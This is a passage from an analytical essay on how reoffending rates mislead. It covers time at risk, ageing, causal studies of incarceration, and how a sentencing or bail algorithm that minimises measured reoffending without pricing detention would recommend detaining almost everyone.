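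An algorithm judged by this rate would score better by identifying the people most likely to reoffend and recommending that they never be released. Holding dangerous people may sometimes be right, but the rate falls just as much when the person held would have committed only one minor theft. Holding anyone whose risk is above the average of those released also lowers the rate, so the algorithm could keep recommending prison for more people until only the least risky person was free.

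A small prison study, *The effect of a peer-led problem-support mentor intervention on self-harm and violence*, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The researchers followed 72 prisoners for up to 16 months. At the end, 37 were still in custody and 35 had been released, nine of whom had returned to prison. Those nine were 12.5 percent of everyone in the study but 26 percent of those released. The study reports 34 percent because it divides the nine by the 26 people who stayed out. The researchers had excluded seven people with life or indeterminate sentences, who had little prospect of leaving during the study.

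The same effect appears in national figures. The ministry's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) reports that the rate for adults leaving custody fell from 44.0 to 40.6 percent in a single quarter. The ministry attributes the fall to a change in who was leaving. In September 2024 the government began releasing some prisoners after 40 percent of their sentences instead of 50 percent, to relieve overcrowding. This released more people with sentences of a year or longer, whose reoffending rate was 22.9 percent. Fewer people left after shorter sentences, and their rate was 68.2 percent. If neither group's rate had changed between the quarters, a drop in the share of people leaving after short sentences from about 47 to 39 percent would have produced the whole fall.

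In this case the figure improved because the government released people earlier. A reoffending rate counted from release can therefore improve with either less prison or more, depending on which people the change adds to or removes from the group released.

### Older people on release

Longer sentences also mean that people are older when they leave prison, and older people reoffend less. In the Scottish Government's *Reconviction rates in Scotland, 2022-2023 cohort*, 31.9 percent of offenders under 21 were reconvicted within a year, compared with 20.2 percent of those over 40. The year is counted from release for people who were imprisoned and from the date of sentence for people given a non-custodial sentence. The two age groups contain different people, so the gap is only a rough guide to how one person changes with age.

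Suppose a person's rate of recorded offences falls by 4 percent with each year of age, whether or not they are in prison. After ten years in prison, a rate of 0.3 a year has dropped to 0.2, and the chance of a recorded offence within three years of release is 45 percent instead of 59 percent. Ten years of freedom would have lowered the rate by the same amount. The improvement is still counted as an effect of prison, because the measure compares someone released at 35 with someone who started probation at 25.

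Ageing can even hide an increase in offending caused by prison. If each year in prison raises the offending rate by 3 percent while ageing lowers it by 4 percent, the three-year reoffending figure after a ten-year sentence is 55 percent, still below 59 percent. But the person's offending rate on release is about a third higher than it would have been at the same age without prison.

The raw figures make long sentences look very successful. In the ministry's 2016/17 data, 66.9 percent of adults with sentences of six months or less reoffended within a year of release, compared with 8.9 percent of those with sentences of more than ten years. The Scottish figures were 60.3 percent for sentences of three months or less and 10.0 percent for sentences of more than four years. Ageing probably explains only part of these gaps, because courts give short and long sentences to different kinds of offenders.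 In Scotland, the reconviction rate was 42.8 percent for people convicted of crimes of dishonesty, such as theft, and 13.3 percent for people convicted of sexual crimes. Eaton and Mews found that people with short prison terms averaged about 65 previous offences.

The ministry's guide says nobody should compare raw reoffending rates to judge which sentences work, because the rates don't account for these differences. But a ministry spokesperson quoted in the Haslemere Herald's *One in six offenders in Waverley went on to reoffend* contrasted a rate of 61.2 percent after sentences of less than a year with a "substantially lower" 22 percent after longer ones, and linked the figures to sentencing reform. An algorithm that learned from the same raw rates could make the same mistake and recommend long sentences because the people who had served them reoffended less.

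The ministry also publishes an adjusted rate for adults. It uses age, gender and criminal history to predict each group's risk, then corrects the raw rate for how that risk differs from a 2011 group's. This should remove part of the advantage that comes from releasing older or less active offenders. The adjustment can't account for people still in prison, because they have no reoffending record to adjust.

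## What studies find about prison and later offending

Judges consider a defendant's record, the offence and anything else they know about the person, and they tend to imprison people who are more likely to reoffend. Suppose a judge sends 100 people with a 60 percent chance of reoffending to prison and puts 100 people with a 40 percent chance on probation. Even if prison has no effect on reoffending, the first group's rate after release will be 20 percentage points higher, and anyone who simply compares the two rates will attribute the difference to prison.

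Rose and Shem-Tov give an idea of the size of this error in North Carolina, where they counted returns to prison within five years of sentencing. In the raw data, a year of incarceration was associated with a 16 percent lower chance of return. The figure was 20 percent after they adjusted for age, criminal history, offence and other recorded facts, and 29 percent when they used only differences in sentence that had little to do with a person's risk. All three figures make prison look more effective than it is, because the count starts at sentencing and so includes time when people were still locked up and had less opportunity to reoffend. But the estimated reduction grew as the method better accounted for who goes to prison, as one would expect if judges imprison riskier people.

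### Matching, cut-offs and random judges

Courts can rarely assign sentences at random, so experiments are scarce. *The Effectiveness of Sentencing Options on Reoffending* (Gormley, Hamilton and Belton, 2022), a review for the Sentencing Council, cites a Swiss experiment that compared community service with up to 14 days in custody and found little difference in reoffending. Most of the people in custody could leave for their jobs every working day, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary prisons.

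Without an experiment, researchers often use matching. They estimate from recorded facts how likely a court was to imprison each person, then compare prisoners with people who had the same estimated chance but received another sentence. Eaton and Mews used more than 150 facts in their English study of short prison terms. Matching can't correct for anything missing from the records, such as the impression a defendant made in court. Gormley and colleagues warn that the choice of facts can change the size of an effect and whether a study finds one.

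Random assignment of judges deals with unrecorded facts too. Suppose a computer allocates cases at random between judge E, who imprisons 40 percent of defendants, and judge F, who imprisons 30 percent. With enough cases, their defendants are alike on average in every respect, recorded or not. If E's defendants average 1.57 new charges over five years and F's average 1.60, the estimated effect of prison is

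(1.57 − 1.60) / (0.40 − 0.30) = −0.3

or 0.3 fewer charges for each additional person in prison. The calculation assumes that the judges affect later offending only through prison, and that the harsher judge never spares someone whom the more lenient one would imprison.

Cut-offs in sentencing guidelines allow a similar calculation. A guideline might permit probation for people with eight points of criminal history but not for people with nine. The two groups are nearly alike, but many more of those with nine points go to prison. Researchers divide the jump in later offending at the cut-off by the jump in time served.

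Both designs estimate the effect only for people whose sentence depends on which judge they draw or on a single point. They provide no direct evidence about people whom every judge would imprison or whom no judge would. They also don't measure whether imprisoning someone deters other people. According to Rose and Shem-Tov, studies of sudden changes in prison populations generally find that at least some kinds of crime rise when incarceration falls.

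### North Carolina's cut-offs

North Carolina's guidelines, in force since October 1994, use a grid with the seriousness of the offence on one side and points for past convictions on the other. A misdemeanor adds one point and a felony two to ten. When courts convict someone of several offences in the same calendar week, only the most serious adds points. Two people with the same two misdemeanors can therefore have different scores if one was convicted of both on a Friday and the other was convicted of one that Friday and the second the following Monday.

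These small differences can determine whether someone goes to prison. For an assault causing serious injury, the chance of incarceration is 33 percentage points higher for a person with nine points than for one with eight. Rose and Shem-Tov combined five such jumps, one for each class of felony they studied, using records of 314,538 people convicted of felonies committed between 1995 and 2014. People just above and below the lines had similar predicted risks of reoffending, and the results held when the researchers classified cases by the original charge, which plea bargaining cannot change.

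The table gives the estimated effect of one year of incarceration. The researchers measured new offences using arrests and convictions, dated by when the offence took place.

| Event within five years of sentencing | Share among people not incarcerated | Effect of one year of incarceration | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to prison | 50.0% | −14.8 points | −29% |
| Any new offence | 50.4% | −6.6 points | −13% |
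| New felony | 37.1% | −4.3 points | −12% |
| New violent offence | 13.1% | −2.8 points | −22% |
| New property offence | 19.6% | −2.2 points | −11% |
| New drug offence | 22.1% | −1.3 points | −6% (not statistically significant) |

The first two events are equally common among people who avoided prison, but the effect on returns to prison is more than twice as large. Much of the difference probably comes from revoked probation, because the return-to-prison measure counts people whom a court imprisoned for breaking the rules of probation.

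Rose and Shem-Tov include revocations partly because probation officers may revoke people they suspect of new crimes, and people whose probation is revoked tend to be at higher risk of offending. Revocation also removes people from the community, which reduces new arrests in the probation group and makes prison's advantage look smaller. When the researchers dropped everyone whose probation was revoked before any new offence, the fall in new offences grew from 13 to 18 percent. They treat 18 percent as an upper bound because it rests on the assumption that the people dropped were no more dangerous than the rest.

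Lost time at risk could explain either figure for new offences. Under the formula given earlier, a year in prison can lower a five-year figure by up to 20 percent without changing anyone's behaviour. The fall in violent offences is slightly larger, at 22 percent, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with 20. Only the fall in returns to prison, the measure that includes revocations, is clearly too large for lost time at risk to explain.

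### Monthly and cumulative offending

Monthly figures give a more direct test. In the first months after sentencing, people above a cut-off were far more likely to be in prison than people below it, and they committed fewer offences. The difference in imprisonment disappeared after about three years, as some people were released and others were imprisoned for new crimes or for breaking probation rules. From then until the eighth year, the two groups' monthly offending rates were indistinguishable. When Rose and Shem-Tov counted only offences after the 36th month, the estimated effects were close to zero and fairly precise.

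Yet cumulatively over eight years, people incarcerated for a year were still 21 percent less likely to return to prison and 17 percent less likely to be arrested for violence.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two groups have 100 people each, and each group commits 30 recorded offences a year when free. One group starts with a year in prison, which does not change how its members behave afterwards.

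| Years since sentencing | Total offences, probation | Total offences, one year in prison | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 60 | −33% |
| 5 | 150 | 120 | −20% |
| 8 | 240 | 210 | −12.5% |

The gap stays at the 30 offences prevented in the first year but shrinks as a percentage, much as the effect on returns to prison did in North Carolina. In year eight, the prison group is behaving no better than the other group, but a cumulative measure still shows a reduction from prison.

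Incapacitation therefore seems to account for most of the fall in offending in North Carolina. The monthly figures show no lasting rise or fall in offending after release. A brief increase is harder to rule out, because the monthly averages for the first three years combine people who had just been released with people in the same group who were still in prison.

Rose and Shem-Tov put the result more favourably, concluding that incarceration substantially reduces reoffending in the years after sentencing and does not increase it in the long run. Both claims fit their data, but readers could easily take the first to mean that people come out of prison less inclined to offend. The researchers themselves think North Carolina's prisons could do more to rehabilitate people.

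They also considered whether closer supervision on probation could explain the results by making crime easier to detect. They found similar patterns at 15 other cut-offs that mainly change the length of a prison term, where the contrast between prison and probation matters less. At another cut-off, people moved from ordinary to more closely supervised probation, and recorded reoffending didn't change. This is good evidence that supervision doesn't explain the results for new offences, but revocations still affect the figures for returns to prison.

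### The first year and the years after it

An average effect per year may hide large differences between the effects of the first year in prison and the third. Judges also give longer sentences to riskier people, so simply comparing one-year and three-year sentences would again mix the effect of prison with differences between the people sentenced. Rose and Shem-Tov therefore considered every pattern of responses that fitted the data around the five cut-offs, and reported the largest and smallest effects among them as bounds. Their main assumption was that, for any given sentence, people who tend to receive longer sentences are at least as likely to return to prison as everyone else.

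| Change in time served | Effect on the chance of returning to prison within five years of sentencing |
|---|---|
| None to 1 year | Between −40 and −18 points |
| 1 to 2 years | Between −20 and +2 points |
| 2 to 3 years | Between −19 and +1 points |
| 3 to 4 years | Between −22 and −5 points |
| None to 3 years | Between −56 and −38 points |

The first year appears to matter most. Under a stronger assumption that limits how much the effect can vary between offences, the first year lowers the chance by about 23 percentage points and the second by about 9.

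Lost time at risk alone would produce a different pattern. With a constant rate of 0.3 recorded offences a year and a five-year count from sentencing, the first year in prison would lower the reoffending figure by 8 points, the second by 11 and the third by 14. Something else must be adding to the effect of the first year. The early part of a sentence could really change behaviour, but revoked probation is again a likely contributor. The first year reduces revocations by between 0.55 and 0.86 per person, the second by at most 0.16, and the third not at all. Under some assumptions, the contrast between the first year and later ones is also weaker when the researchers exclude people whose probation was revoked before any new offence.

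Rose and Shem-Tov modelled shortening long prison sentences and using the freed places to give more people a short one. For moderately serious crimes such as robbery or theft, cutting the average sentence by about half and imprisoning nearly everyone for at least three months could lower the rate of return to prison by almost 3.5 percentage points. They say a full comparison of costs and benefits might still favour less incarceration overall. Part of the predicted drop probably comes from taking people off probation, where breaking a rule could have sent them to prison. A court that judged itself by returns to prison could therefore imprison many people who would otherwise have stayed in the community.

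### Random judges in Ohio and Virginia

Kamat, Norris and Pecenco (2024), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Policy Effects in the Criminal Justice System*, used the random assignment of judges in the three Ohio counties that contain Cleveland, Columbus and Cincinnati. Their records run from the early 1990s to 2016, and they counted new charges for five years after each case was filed.

Judges in Ohio influence both whether the court convicts a defendant and whether a convicted person goes to prison or jail. This complicates the simple calculation with judges E and F, because if E also convicts more people, the difference in later charges may come from the extra convictions instead of the extra prison terms. Kamat and colleagues therefore modelled the two decisions separately. Their estimates are ranges because the data can't show exactly which defendants each judge would have treated differently.

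For people facing felony charges, incarceration instead of a conviction without custody reduced new charges by 0.345 to 0.379 per person over the five years. The extra sentence averaged a little over a year, so a full year prevented about 0.33 to 0.36 charges, close to the 0.3 a year in the examples above.

The timing again points to incapacitation. In the first year after filing, people sentenced to incarceration spent about 200 more days locked up than similar people who were convicted but not incarcerated. By the third year, the difference was 25 days. New charges fell sharply in the first year and slightly in the second. Kamat and colleagues found essentially no further effect on new charges once the difference in custody had faded.

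Jail for misdemeanors had no detectable effect on later offending. It added only about 30 days in custody, which is too little time for incapacitation to prevent much crime. The estimates rule out an increase or decrease of more than about 0.15 charges, so they are also evidence against the idea that a month in jail does large harm by itself.

Conviction was more damaging. Among people facing misdemeanor charges who had no earlier felony conviction, being convicted rather than having the case dismissed led to between 0.165 and 0.817 more charges over five years. Kamat and colleagues suggest that a record makes it harder to find work, and that police and prosecutors who see it may treat the person more harshly. The second explanation is partly a measurement problem, because harsher treatment can produce more charges for the same behaviour. They support this explanation with their finding that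 the effect was larger on later convictions than on later charges.

*Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) also compared judges, and found a similar pattern for felony defendants in Virginia. Conviction without custody led to a large and long-lasting increase in recidivism compared with dismissal. Incarceration led to a short-run reduction compared with conviction without custody, which the paper describes as consistent with incapacitation. An earlier abstract by Ouss places the reduction in the first year and reports no effect in the longer term.

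So prison's apparent success also depends on what it is compared with. If conviction raises later offending, a tool that compares prison with probation will miss that harm, because everyone in the comparison has already been convicted. A prosecutor, by contrast, decides whether to bring the case at all. Kamat and colleagues estimate that courts could reduce crime by dismissing the weakest misdemeanor cases.

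*Revisiting the Lasting Impacts of Incarceration* (Humphries, Macaire and colleagues, 2025), a second Virginia study, used a different method. It matched people who went to prison with similar people who did not, then compared how each group's circumstances changed over time. It found no change in recidivism beyond the period of incapacitation. But seven years after sentencing, incarceration had reduced home ownership by 12 percent, car ownership by 18 percent and college enrolment by 15 percent, none of which a reoffending measure would capture.

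The estimated cost of preventing a crime through prison depends on what researchers count. Kamat and colleagues estimate that prison in Ohio costs between $55,000 and $105,000 for each crime it averts. Rose and Shem-Tov calculate that the first year of prison in North Carolina recovers its cost if preventing an offence or revocation is worth about $9,300 to $23,400. Their figure is lower partly because they include averted revocations and subtract the cost of later prison stays that the first stay prevents.

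### Short sentences and the year after release

The English evidence on short sentences looks less favorable to prison. Eaton and Mews found that reoffending was 3.7 percentage points higher after prison terms under 12 months than after community orders, and 4.1 points higher than after suspended sentences, which send a person to prison only if they break the conditions. Incapacitation cannot account for much of the difference, since both the prison group and the comparison groups had a year in the community.

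Unrecorded facts could account for some of the difference in reoffending. In the North Carolina data, judges imprisoned people who were riskier than their records showed, which made prison look worse in the adjusted comparison than in the cut-off comparison. English judges probably do the same to some extent. A magistrate choosing between a suspended sentence and immediate custody may know that the defendant ignored earlier help or has nowhere to live, and the 150 recorded facts may not fully capture that.

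Gormley and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Petrich and others (2021) that pooled 981 estimates from 116 studies and found that custody was associated with an 8 percent increase in reoffending. Studies that used matching found smaller effects than studies that used regression alone, so better comparisons may reduce the apparent harm. Petrich and others do not consider the increase firmly established, but they are much more confident that custody does not reduce reoffending compared with other sentences.

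Another review, by Loeffler and Nagin (2022), concluded that most studies find imprisonment has little effect on recidivism, while a smaller number find significant effects in one direction or the other. Gormley and colleagues consider the case against short custodial sentences among the most robust findings in the field. The evidence that these sentences are no better than community sentences at reducing reoffending does seem strong. It is plausible that they increase reoffending, but the evidence for this relies more heavily on matching.

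Findings on longer terms are less consistent. Gormley and colleagues cite a study of Florida felony sentences between 1994 and 2002. The likelihood of reoffending rose with time served up to a year, fell during the second year, stayed roughly level until the fifth, and declined slowly after six years. Dutch research found little relationship between the length of a term and reoffending. A study of American federal prisoners suggested that sentences could be 7.5 months shorter without affecting reoffending.

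Ageing complicates all comparisons between longer and shorter terms. If researchers match people on age at sentencing, longer terms keep the advantage of releasing people when they are older. Matching on age at release removes that advantage, but then the people compared committed their original crimes at different ages. The slow decline after six years in Florida could reflect reform, ageing or both.

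### Detention before trial

Detention before trial is the clearest case for separate counts. Kamat and colleagues cite three studies, including one by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), as evidence that detention typically increases reoffending. Based on their own results, they suggest this happens because detention makes conviction more likely, and conviction raises later offending. In Ohio, a month in jail after conviction had no detectable effect on reoffending, so if a similar period before trial increases it, the increase may come mainly from the conviction.

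The measured effect of detention can depend on whether a study counts arrests before the court disposes of the case (by verdict, plea or dismissal), after it, or both. Suppose detention prevents 15 arrests per 100 people while their cases are pending and causes 15 more afterwards. Counting only the arrests before disposition would show a large benefit, counting only those after it would show an equally large harm, and counting both would show no net effect. If a bail algorithm is trained or judged only on arrests before disposition, any later harm is left out.

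### Texas, Norway and the limits of the metric

Studies can also reach different results for reasons other than what they count. Rose and Shem-Tov contrast their findings with two studies that also used the assignment of judges. Mueller-Smith (2015) found that prison increased reoffending in Harris County, Texas. Bhuller and colleagues (2020) found that prison substantially reduced reoffending in Norway, by more than Rose and Shem-Tov found in North Carolina.

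Lost time at risk can't explain the Texas result, because it can only lower measured reoffending. If the count included time in custody, the harm after release must have been large enough to outweigh that reduction. Harris County's prisoners, its prisons or the alternatives to prison may have differed from those elsewhere, or the judge comparison may have picked up effects of something other than incarceration. Kamat and colleagues checked for the last problem in Ohio and found that it hardly affected their estimate for incarceration. They argue that conflicts between studies mostly disappear once researchers separate conviction from incarceration. This explains the results for minor charges well, since conviction is the main sanction there, but it leaves Texas as an exception among studies of felony incarceration.

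The Norwegian result is easier to connect to the setting, because Rose and Shem-Tov describe Norway's prisons as better at rehabilitating people than American ones. Conditions also seem to matter within a country. Gormley and colleagues cite research on 24,508 prisoners in England and Wales that linked lower reoffending to prisons that inmates considered humane, safe, legitimate and well policed. The inmates were not assigned to prisons at random, so some of that link may reflect differences between the people each prison held.

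A study's design can affect its findings as much as its location does. Rose and Shem-Tov report that Estelle and Phillips (2018) found that harsher sentences reduced reoffending by drunk drivers when they estimated the effect using sentencing guidelines, but not when they used the assignment of judges. The two methods may have measured the effect on different people, since drivers close to a guideline cut-off are not necessarily those on whom judges disagree.

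The setting therefore affects whether people leave prison more or less inclined to offend, and it may explain the opposite results in Texas and Norway. In the studies from North Carolina, Ohio and Virginia, the effect after release is close to zero, and whether prison appears to reduce reoffending depends more on the measure chosen. Among the same North Carolina defendants, a year in prison reduces returns to prison within three years of sentencing by 44 percent and new offences over five years by 13 percent, but has almost no effect on offences committed after the third year.

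## What an optimiser recommends when reoffending is the only cost

Suppose an algorithm recommends whether a court should detain or release each defendant, and its only objective is to minimise measured reoffending. The algorithm searches for a *decision rule*, which assigns a decision to every defendant based on recorded facts such as age and criminal history. Machine-learning researchers call this search policy learning.

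### The detention threshold

For a defendant with recorded facts x, let f(x) be the probability of a recorded offence during the follow-up period if the court releases them, and h(x) the probability if the court holds them. Let d(x) be 1 if the rule detains the person and 0 if it releases them. The expected reoffending rate under the rule is

E[d(x)h(x) + (1 − d(x))f(x)]

where E means the average over all defendants. Nothing in this expression counts the harm of detention, which makes that harm an *omitted cost*. To include it, the developer can add a price c for each person detained, in the same units as reoffending. A price of 0.3 means that ten detentions are as bad as three people reoffending. The total cost is then

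E[d(x)(h(x) + c) + (1 − d(x))f(x)] = E[f(x)] + E[d(x)(h(x) + c − f(x))]

The term E[f(x)] is the reoffending rate if the court releases everyone, so it is the same for every rule. A rule can affect only the last term, and it makes that term as small as possible by detaining exactly those people for whom h(x) + c is less than f(x). The best rule is therefore to detain when

f(x) − h(x) > c

In words, the algorithm detains someone when detention lowers their chance of a recorded offence by more than the price of detention.

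If detention fills the follow-up period and offences in custody are never recorded, h(x) is zero. If c is also zero, the condition becomes f(x) > 0, and the algorithm recommends detaining everyone who has any risk of reoffending. Better predictions don't help much, because lowering someone's estimated risk from 20 percent to 2 percent leaves the recommendation unchanged.

In a hypothetical group of 300 defendants, 100 have a 5 percent chance of a recorded offence if released, 100 have a 20 percent chance and 100 have a 60 percent chance. In this example, none can have a new offence recorded while in custody.

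| Who is detained | People detained | Expected number who reoffend | Total cost, c = 0 | Total cost, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| The 60% group | 100 | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| The 20% and 60% groups | 200 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Everyone | 300 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

With c = 0, the algorithm detains all 300 people. In the 5 percent group, it detains 20 people for each one who would have reoffended, and it would still detain them all if the ratio were 2,000 to one. With c = 0.3, it detains only the 60 percent group, and detaining everyone is worse than releasing everyone.

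A small change in c can greatly change how many people the algorithm detains. Oregon's Public Safety Checklist estimates the risk of a new felony conviction within three years of release from prison or the start of probation. According to the State of Oregon, the rate was 10 percent for the lowest-risk fifth of offenders, 28 percent for the middle three-fifths and 55 percent for the highest-risk fifth. If everyone had the average risk of their group and h(x) were zero, the algorithm would detain 20 percent of them with c set at 0.3 and 80 percent with c set at 0.25. The checklist itself does not recommend whom to detain. It gives judges information about a person's risk, and the judges decide the sentence.

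### Choosing the length of a sentence

A sentencing court also decides how long to hold someone. In the earlier formula, a person who serves S years of a T-year follow-up period has a 1 − e^(−r(T − S)) chance of a recorded offence. If each year in prison has a price k, the algorithm chooses the S that minimises

1 − e^(−r(T − S)) + kS

The table gives this total for r = 0.3 and T = 3.

| Years served | Total cost, k = 0.1 | Total cost, k = 0.2 |
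|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The algorithm recommends three years at the lower price and no prison at the higher one. It would never recommend one or two years, whatever the price, because each extra year has the same price but lowers the reoffending figure by more than the year before. If the first year is worth adding, the second and third are worth even more.

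With k = 0, sentences of three years, ten years and life all tie. Any positive weight on prison time breaks the tie in favour of the shortest, so whenever the algorithm recommends prison, it recommends exactly three years. The follow-up period, which officials may have chosen for convenience, then sets the length of the sentence. At k = 0.1, extending the follow-up period from three years to five would extend the recommended sentence to five years. With a ten-year follow-up period, the algorithm would recommend no prison, because ten years in prison would count for 1.0 and the chance of reoffending can't exceed that.

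### What the price has to cover

A realistic assessment of a prison sentence would include the person's lost liberty, the money spent on prison, and the harm to families and future earnings. Wolff (2008), in *Evidence-Based Judicial Discretion*, describes a construction worker in rural Missouri with sole custody of two small children. A sheriff found the remains of a marijuana cigarette in his apartment. He pleaded guilty to possession with intent to distribute, although there was no evidence of distribution, and got 120 days in prison followed by probation. Wolff asks who looked after the children and whether the man could find work afterwards, which a count of reoffending would not record.

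*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) notes that the law requires judges making pretrial release decisions to balance the risks against the cost of incarceration. The paper's data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, 109 of which were followed by new violent criminal activity. If detention prevented all violence and had no cost, an algorithm would detain everyone who posed any risk, or about 17 people for each one who went on to violence.

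Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a new scoring rule that would be very unlikely to do worse than the existing one, which flags some people as at elevated risk of violence. Their method classified more people as lower risk when they assigned a low enough cost to a new violent offence, and kept the existing rule when that cost was high. They also tried to improve the tool's recommendation between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person leave on a signed promise, but the data were too noisy to justify any change. The study concerns bail conditions, and some people given cash bail pay it and go home.

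A penalty for detention that suits one measure of reoffending may not suit another. In Dane County, about 6 percent of cases led to new violence, so a penalty of 0.3 would mean releasing almost everyone if the algorithm counted only violent offences. The same penalty would lead to far more detention if it counted any arrest. An algorithm that minimises arrests also gives shoplifting as much weight as a serious assault.

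An algorithm can reasonably report only which decision leads to the least reoffending, and leave the judge to weigh that against the harm of detention and everything else, if the reoffending figures show real differences between defendants. But when h(x) is close to zero, the algorithm recommends detention for nearly everyone, so the judge learns almost nothing from the recommendation about the person in court. An estimate of f(x) would be more useful, because the judge could compare it with the harm of holding that person.

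### A rule learned from COMPAS data

Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, learned a rule of this type from real records. They used it to illustrate a statistical method that estimates how a decision's effect differs between people while limiting the differences between groups, such as racial groups. They did not propose the rule as a tool for courts.

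The study used the COMPAS data that ProPublica had collected, restricted to 3,175 African-American and 2,013 Caucasian defendants. The decision was whether to release or incarcerate each defendant before trial, and the outcome was rearrest within two years. Apart from race, the only facts about each defendant were age, sex and number of prior arrests. The target rule, which is the threshold rule with c = 0, releases a person if their risk of rearrest is lower after release than after incarceration, and otherwise incarcerates them.

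Kim and Zubizarreta estimated the effect of release from the defendants' characteristics, choosing the weights that gave the smallest squared error. They could also limit the difference in the average estimated effect between the two racial groups, from zero, which required equal averages, to infinity, which imposed no constraint. They fitted the rules on about two-thirds of the data and evaluated them on the rest, alongside three rules from existing methods that had no fairness limit.

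| Rule | Estimated risk of rearrest | Racial gap among all defendants | Racial gap among those who benefit from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing methods, no fairness limit | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Kim and Zubizarreta's method, no fairness limit | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| The same method, limit of zero | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The racial gap among all defendants is the difference between the two groups in the share of people the rule would release. Every rule without a fairness limit had a large gap and would incarcerate a larger share of the African-American defendants. A limit of zero greatly reduced the gap but did not eliminate it, because the limit applies to the estimated effects of release, and decisions can be unequal even when the average effects are equal.

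Kim and Zubizarreta describe the effect on risk as small, but the estimated risk rose from 0.27 under their own rule without a limit to 0.34 with one, or about seven more people rearrested for every 100 defendants. Some of that rise may not reflect more crime, since police detect offences by Black and white people at different rates.

A fairness limit can't replace counting detention as a harm. A rule that detained every defendant would satisfy the limit, because it would have no racial gap. An algorithm can narrow a gap either by releasing more Black defendants or by detaining more white ones. The published comparison covers risk and disparity but not how many people each rule would detain, so it doesn't show which happened.

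The figures also show that the rules did not detain everyone. If incarceration had reduced the chance of rearrest to zero, the target rule would have incarcerated all defendants, and both the risk and the racial gap would have been zero. In many cases, pretrial detention probably ended long before the two years did, leaving people time to be rearrested. The extent to which detention lowered the count also depends on when the two years began, which the main text of the article doesn't specify. The study is therefore a real example of an objective that places no penalty on detention, but it does not show the extreme result of an algorithm detaining everyone.

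### The causal assumptions

The estimated risks also depend on three assumptions common in causal research. One is *consistency*, which means that a person's recorded outcome is the outcome of the decision as the study defines it. The study defines only two decisions, release and incarceration. A person held for two nights and a person held for nine months would both count as incarcerated, although their opportunities to be rearrested differ greatly. The estimate for incarceration is therefore an average over whatever lengths of detention occurred in the data.

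*No unmeasured confounding* means that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, those released and those held would have had the same risk of rearrest under the same decision. This is hard to believe when the records include only race, age, sex and prior arrests. Judges also know the current charge and may know whether the person has a job or has missed court before. Some defendants also stay in jail because they can't pay bail. If these courts held people who were riskier than their records showed, as judges did in North Carolina, the algorithm would release too many people by its own standard.

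The error could also go in the other direction. Some defendants held before trial go straight to prison after conviction, so they have little time to be rearrested within the two years. If those people faced more serious charges, the effect of their later sentences would look like an effect of pretrial detention.

*Positivity* means that every kind of defendant has some chance of release and some chance of incarceration, so the data allow a comparison between the two for each kind. This is easier to satisfy when the data record only a few facts about each defendant, because many people share each combination. Adding the charge, employment and other details would make the assumption about confounding more plausible but leave fewer comparable people in each group.

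Kim and Zubizarreta's method combines a model of who gets rearrested with a model of who gets released. It is doubly robust, meaning that its estimates approach the right answer as the data grow if either model is accurate. This protects against one badly fitted model, but not against a factor missing from the data that influenced both release and rearrest. Testing the rules on separate data doesn't solve this either. Nobody released or detained people according to these rules, so the estimated risks in the test data rely on the same assumptions.

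### Confining every young offender in Utah

An algorithm that does not count confinement as a harm can recommend it for reasons that have little to do with incapacitation. Manski (2019) shows this in *Econometrics for Decision Making* with data that he and Nagin analysed in 1998. The data cover boys in Utah who were born between 1970 and 1974 and convicted before they turned 16. Judges could order residential confinement or a sentence without it. Success meant committing no new offence in the two years after sentencing.

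Manski compares two policies, confining every young offender and confining none. In practice, judges confined 11 percent of the boys, and 23 percent of those succeeded. Of the 89 percent they did not confine, 41 percent succeeded.

The *empirical success rule* chooses whichever option has the better record. Since 41 is more than 23, it selects no confinement. This would be the right choice if judges had assigned sentences at random, but they may have confined the boys who were most likely to reoffend anyway.

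*Minimax regret* makes no assumption about how judges chose. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the better option. The rule finds the largest regret compatible with the data for each option, then selects the option whose largest regret is smaller.

If the state confined everyone, the boys who were actually confined would contribute 0.11 × 0.23, or 2.5 percentage points, to the success rate. Nobody knows how the other 89 percent would have done in confinement. They might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.5 to 91.5 percent. If the state confined no one, the boys who were not confined would contribute 0.89 × 0.41, or 36.5 points, and only the other 11 percent of outcomes would be unknown.

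| Policy | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone | 2.5% | 91.5% | 47.5 − 2.5 = 45 points |
| Confine no one | 36.5% | 47.5% | 91.5 − 36.5 = 55 points |

Minimax regret selects confinement for everyone, although the boys who were confined did worse. This is because judges had rarely used confinement, so too little was known about it to rule out that it would have worked extremely well.

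Changing how often judges used confinement shows that the recommendation results from uncertainty. If judges had confined half of the boys and the two success rates had stayed the same, the maximum regret would have been 59 points for confining everyone and 41 for confining no one, so the rule would have recommended confining no one. With these success rates, the rule would select confinement only if judges had used it for less than 25 percent of offenders. It would also select a compulsory reading course if 11 percent of the boys had taken one and 23 percent of those had succeeded.

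Incapacitation may still have affected the data. The two years began at sentencing, so confined boys had less time in the community to reoffend. But their 23 percent success rate, the lower of the two, already includes any benefit from this.

Manski uses the example to compare ways of making decisions under uncertainty. If the state could treat similar offenders differently, it would follow minimax regret by confining a randomly chosen 55 percent of them, which would reduce the maximum regret to about 25 points. Laws or norms that require equal treatment may rule this out.

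Neither version of the calculation counts confinement as a harm. If confining one boy counted as a harm of c, with one boy reoffending counted as 1, the maximum regret of confining everyone would rise to 0.45 + c and that of confining no one would fall to 0.55 − c. The recommendation would therefore switch to confining no one if c were above about 0.05, which means the state regarded confining 20 boys as even slightly worse than one boy reoffending.

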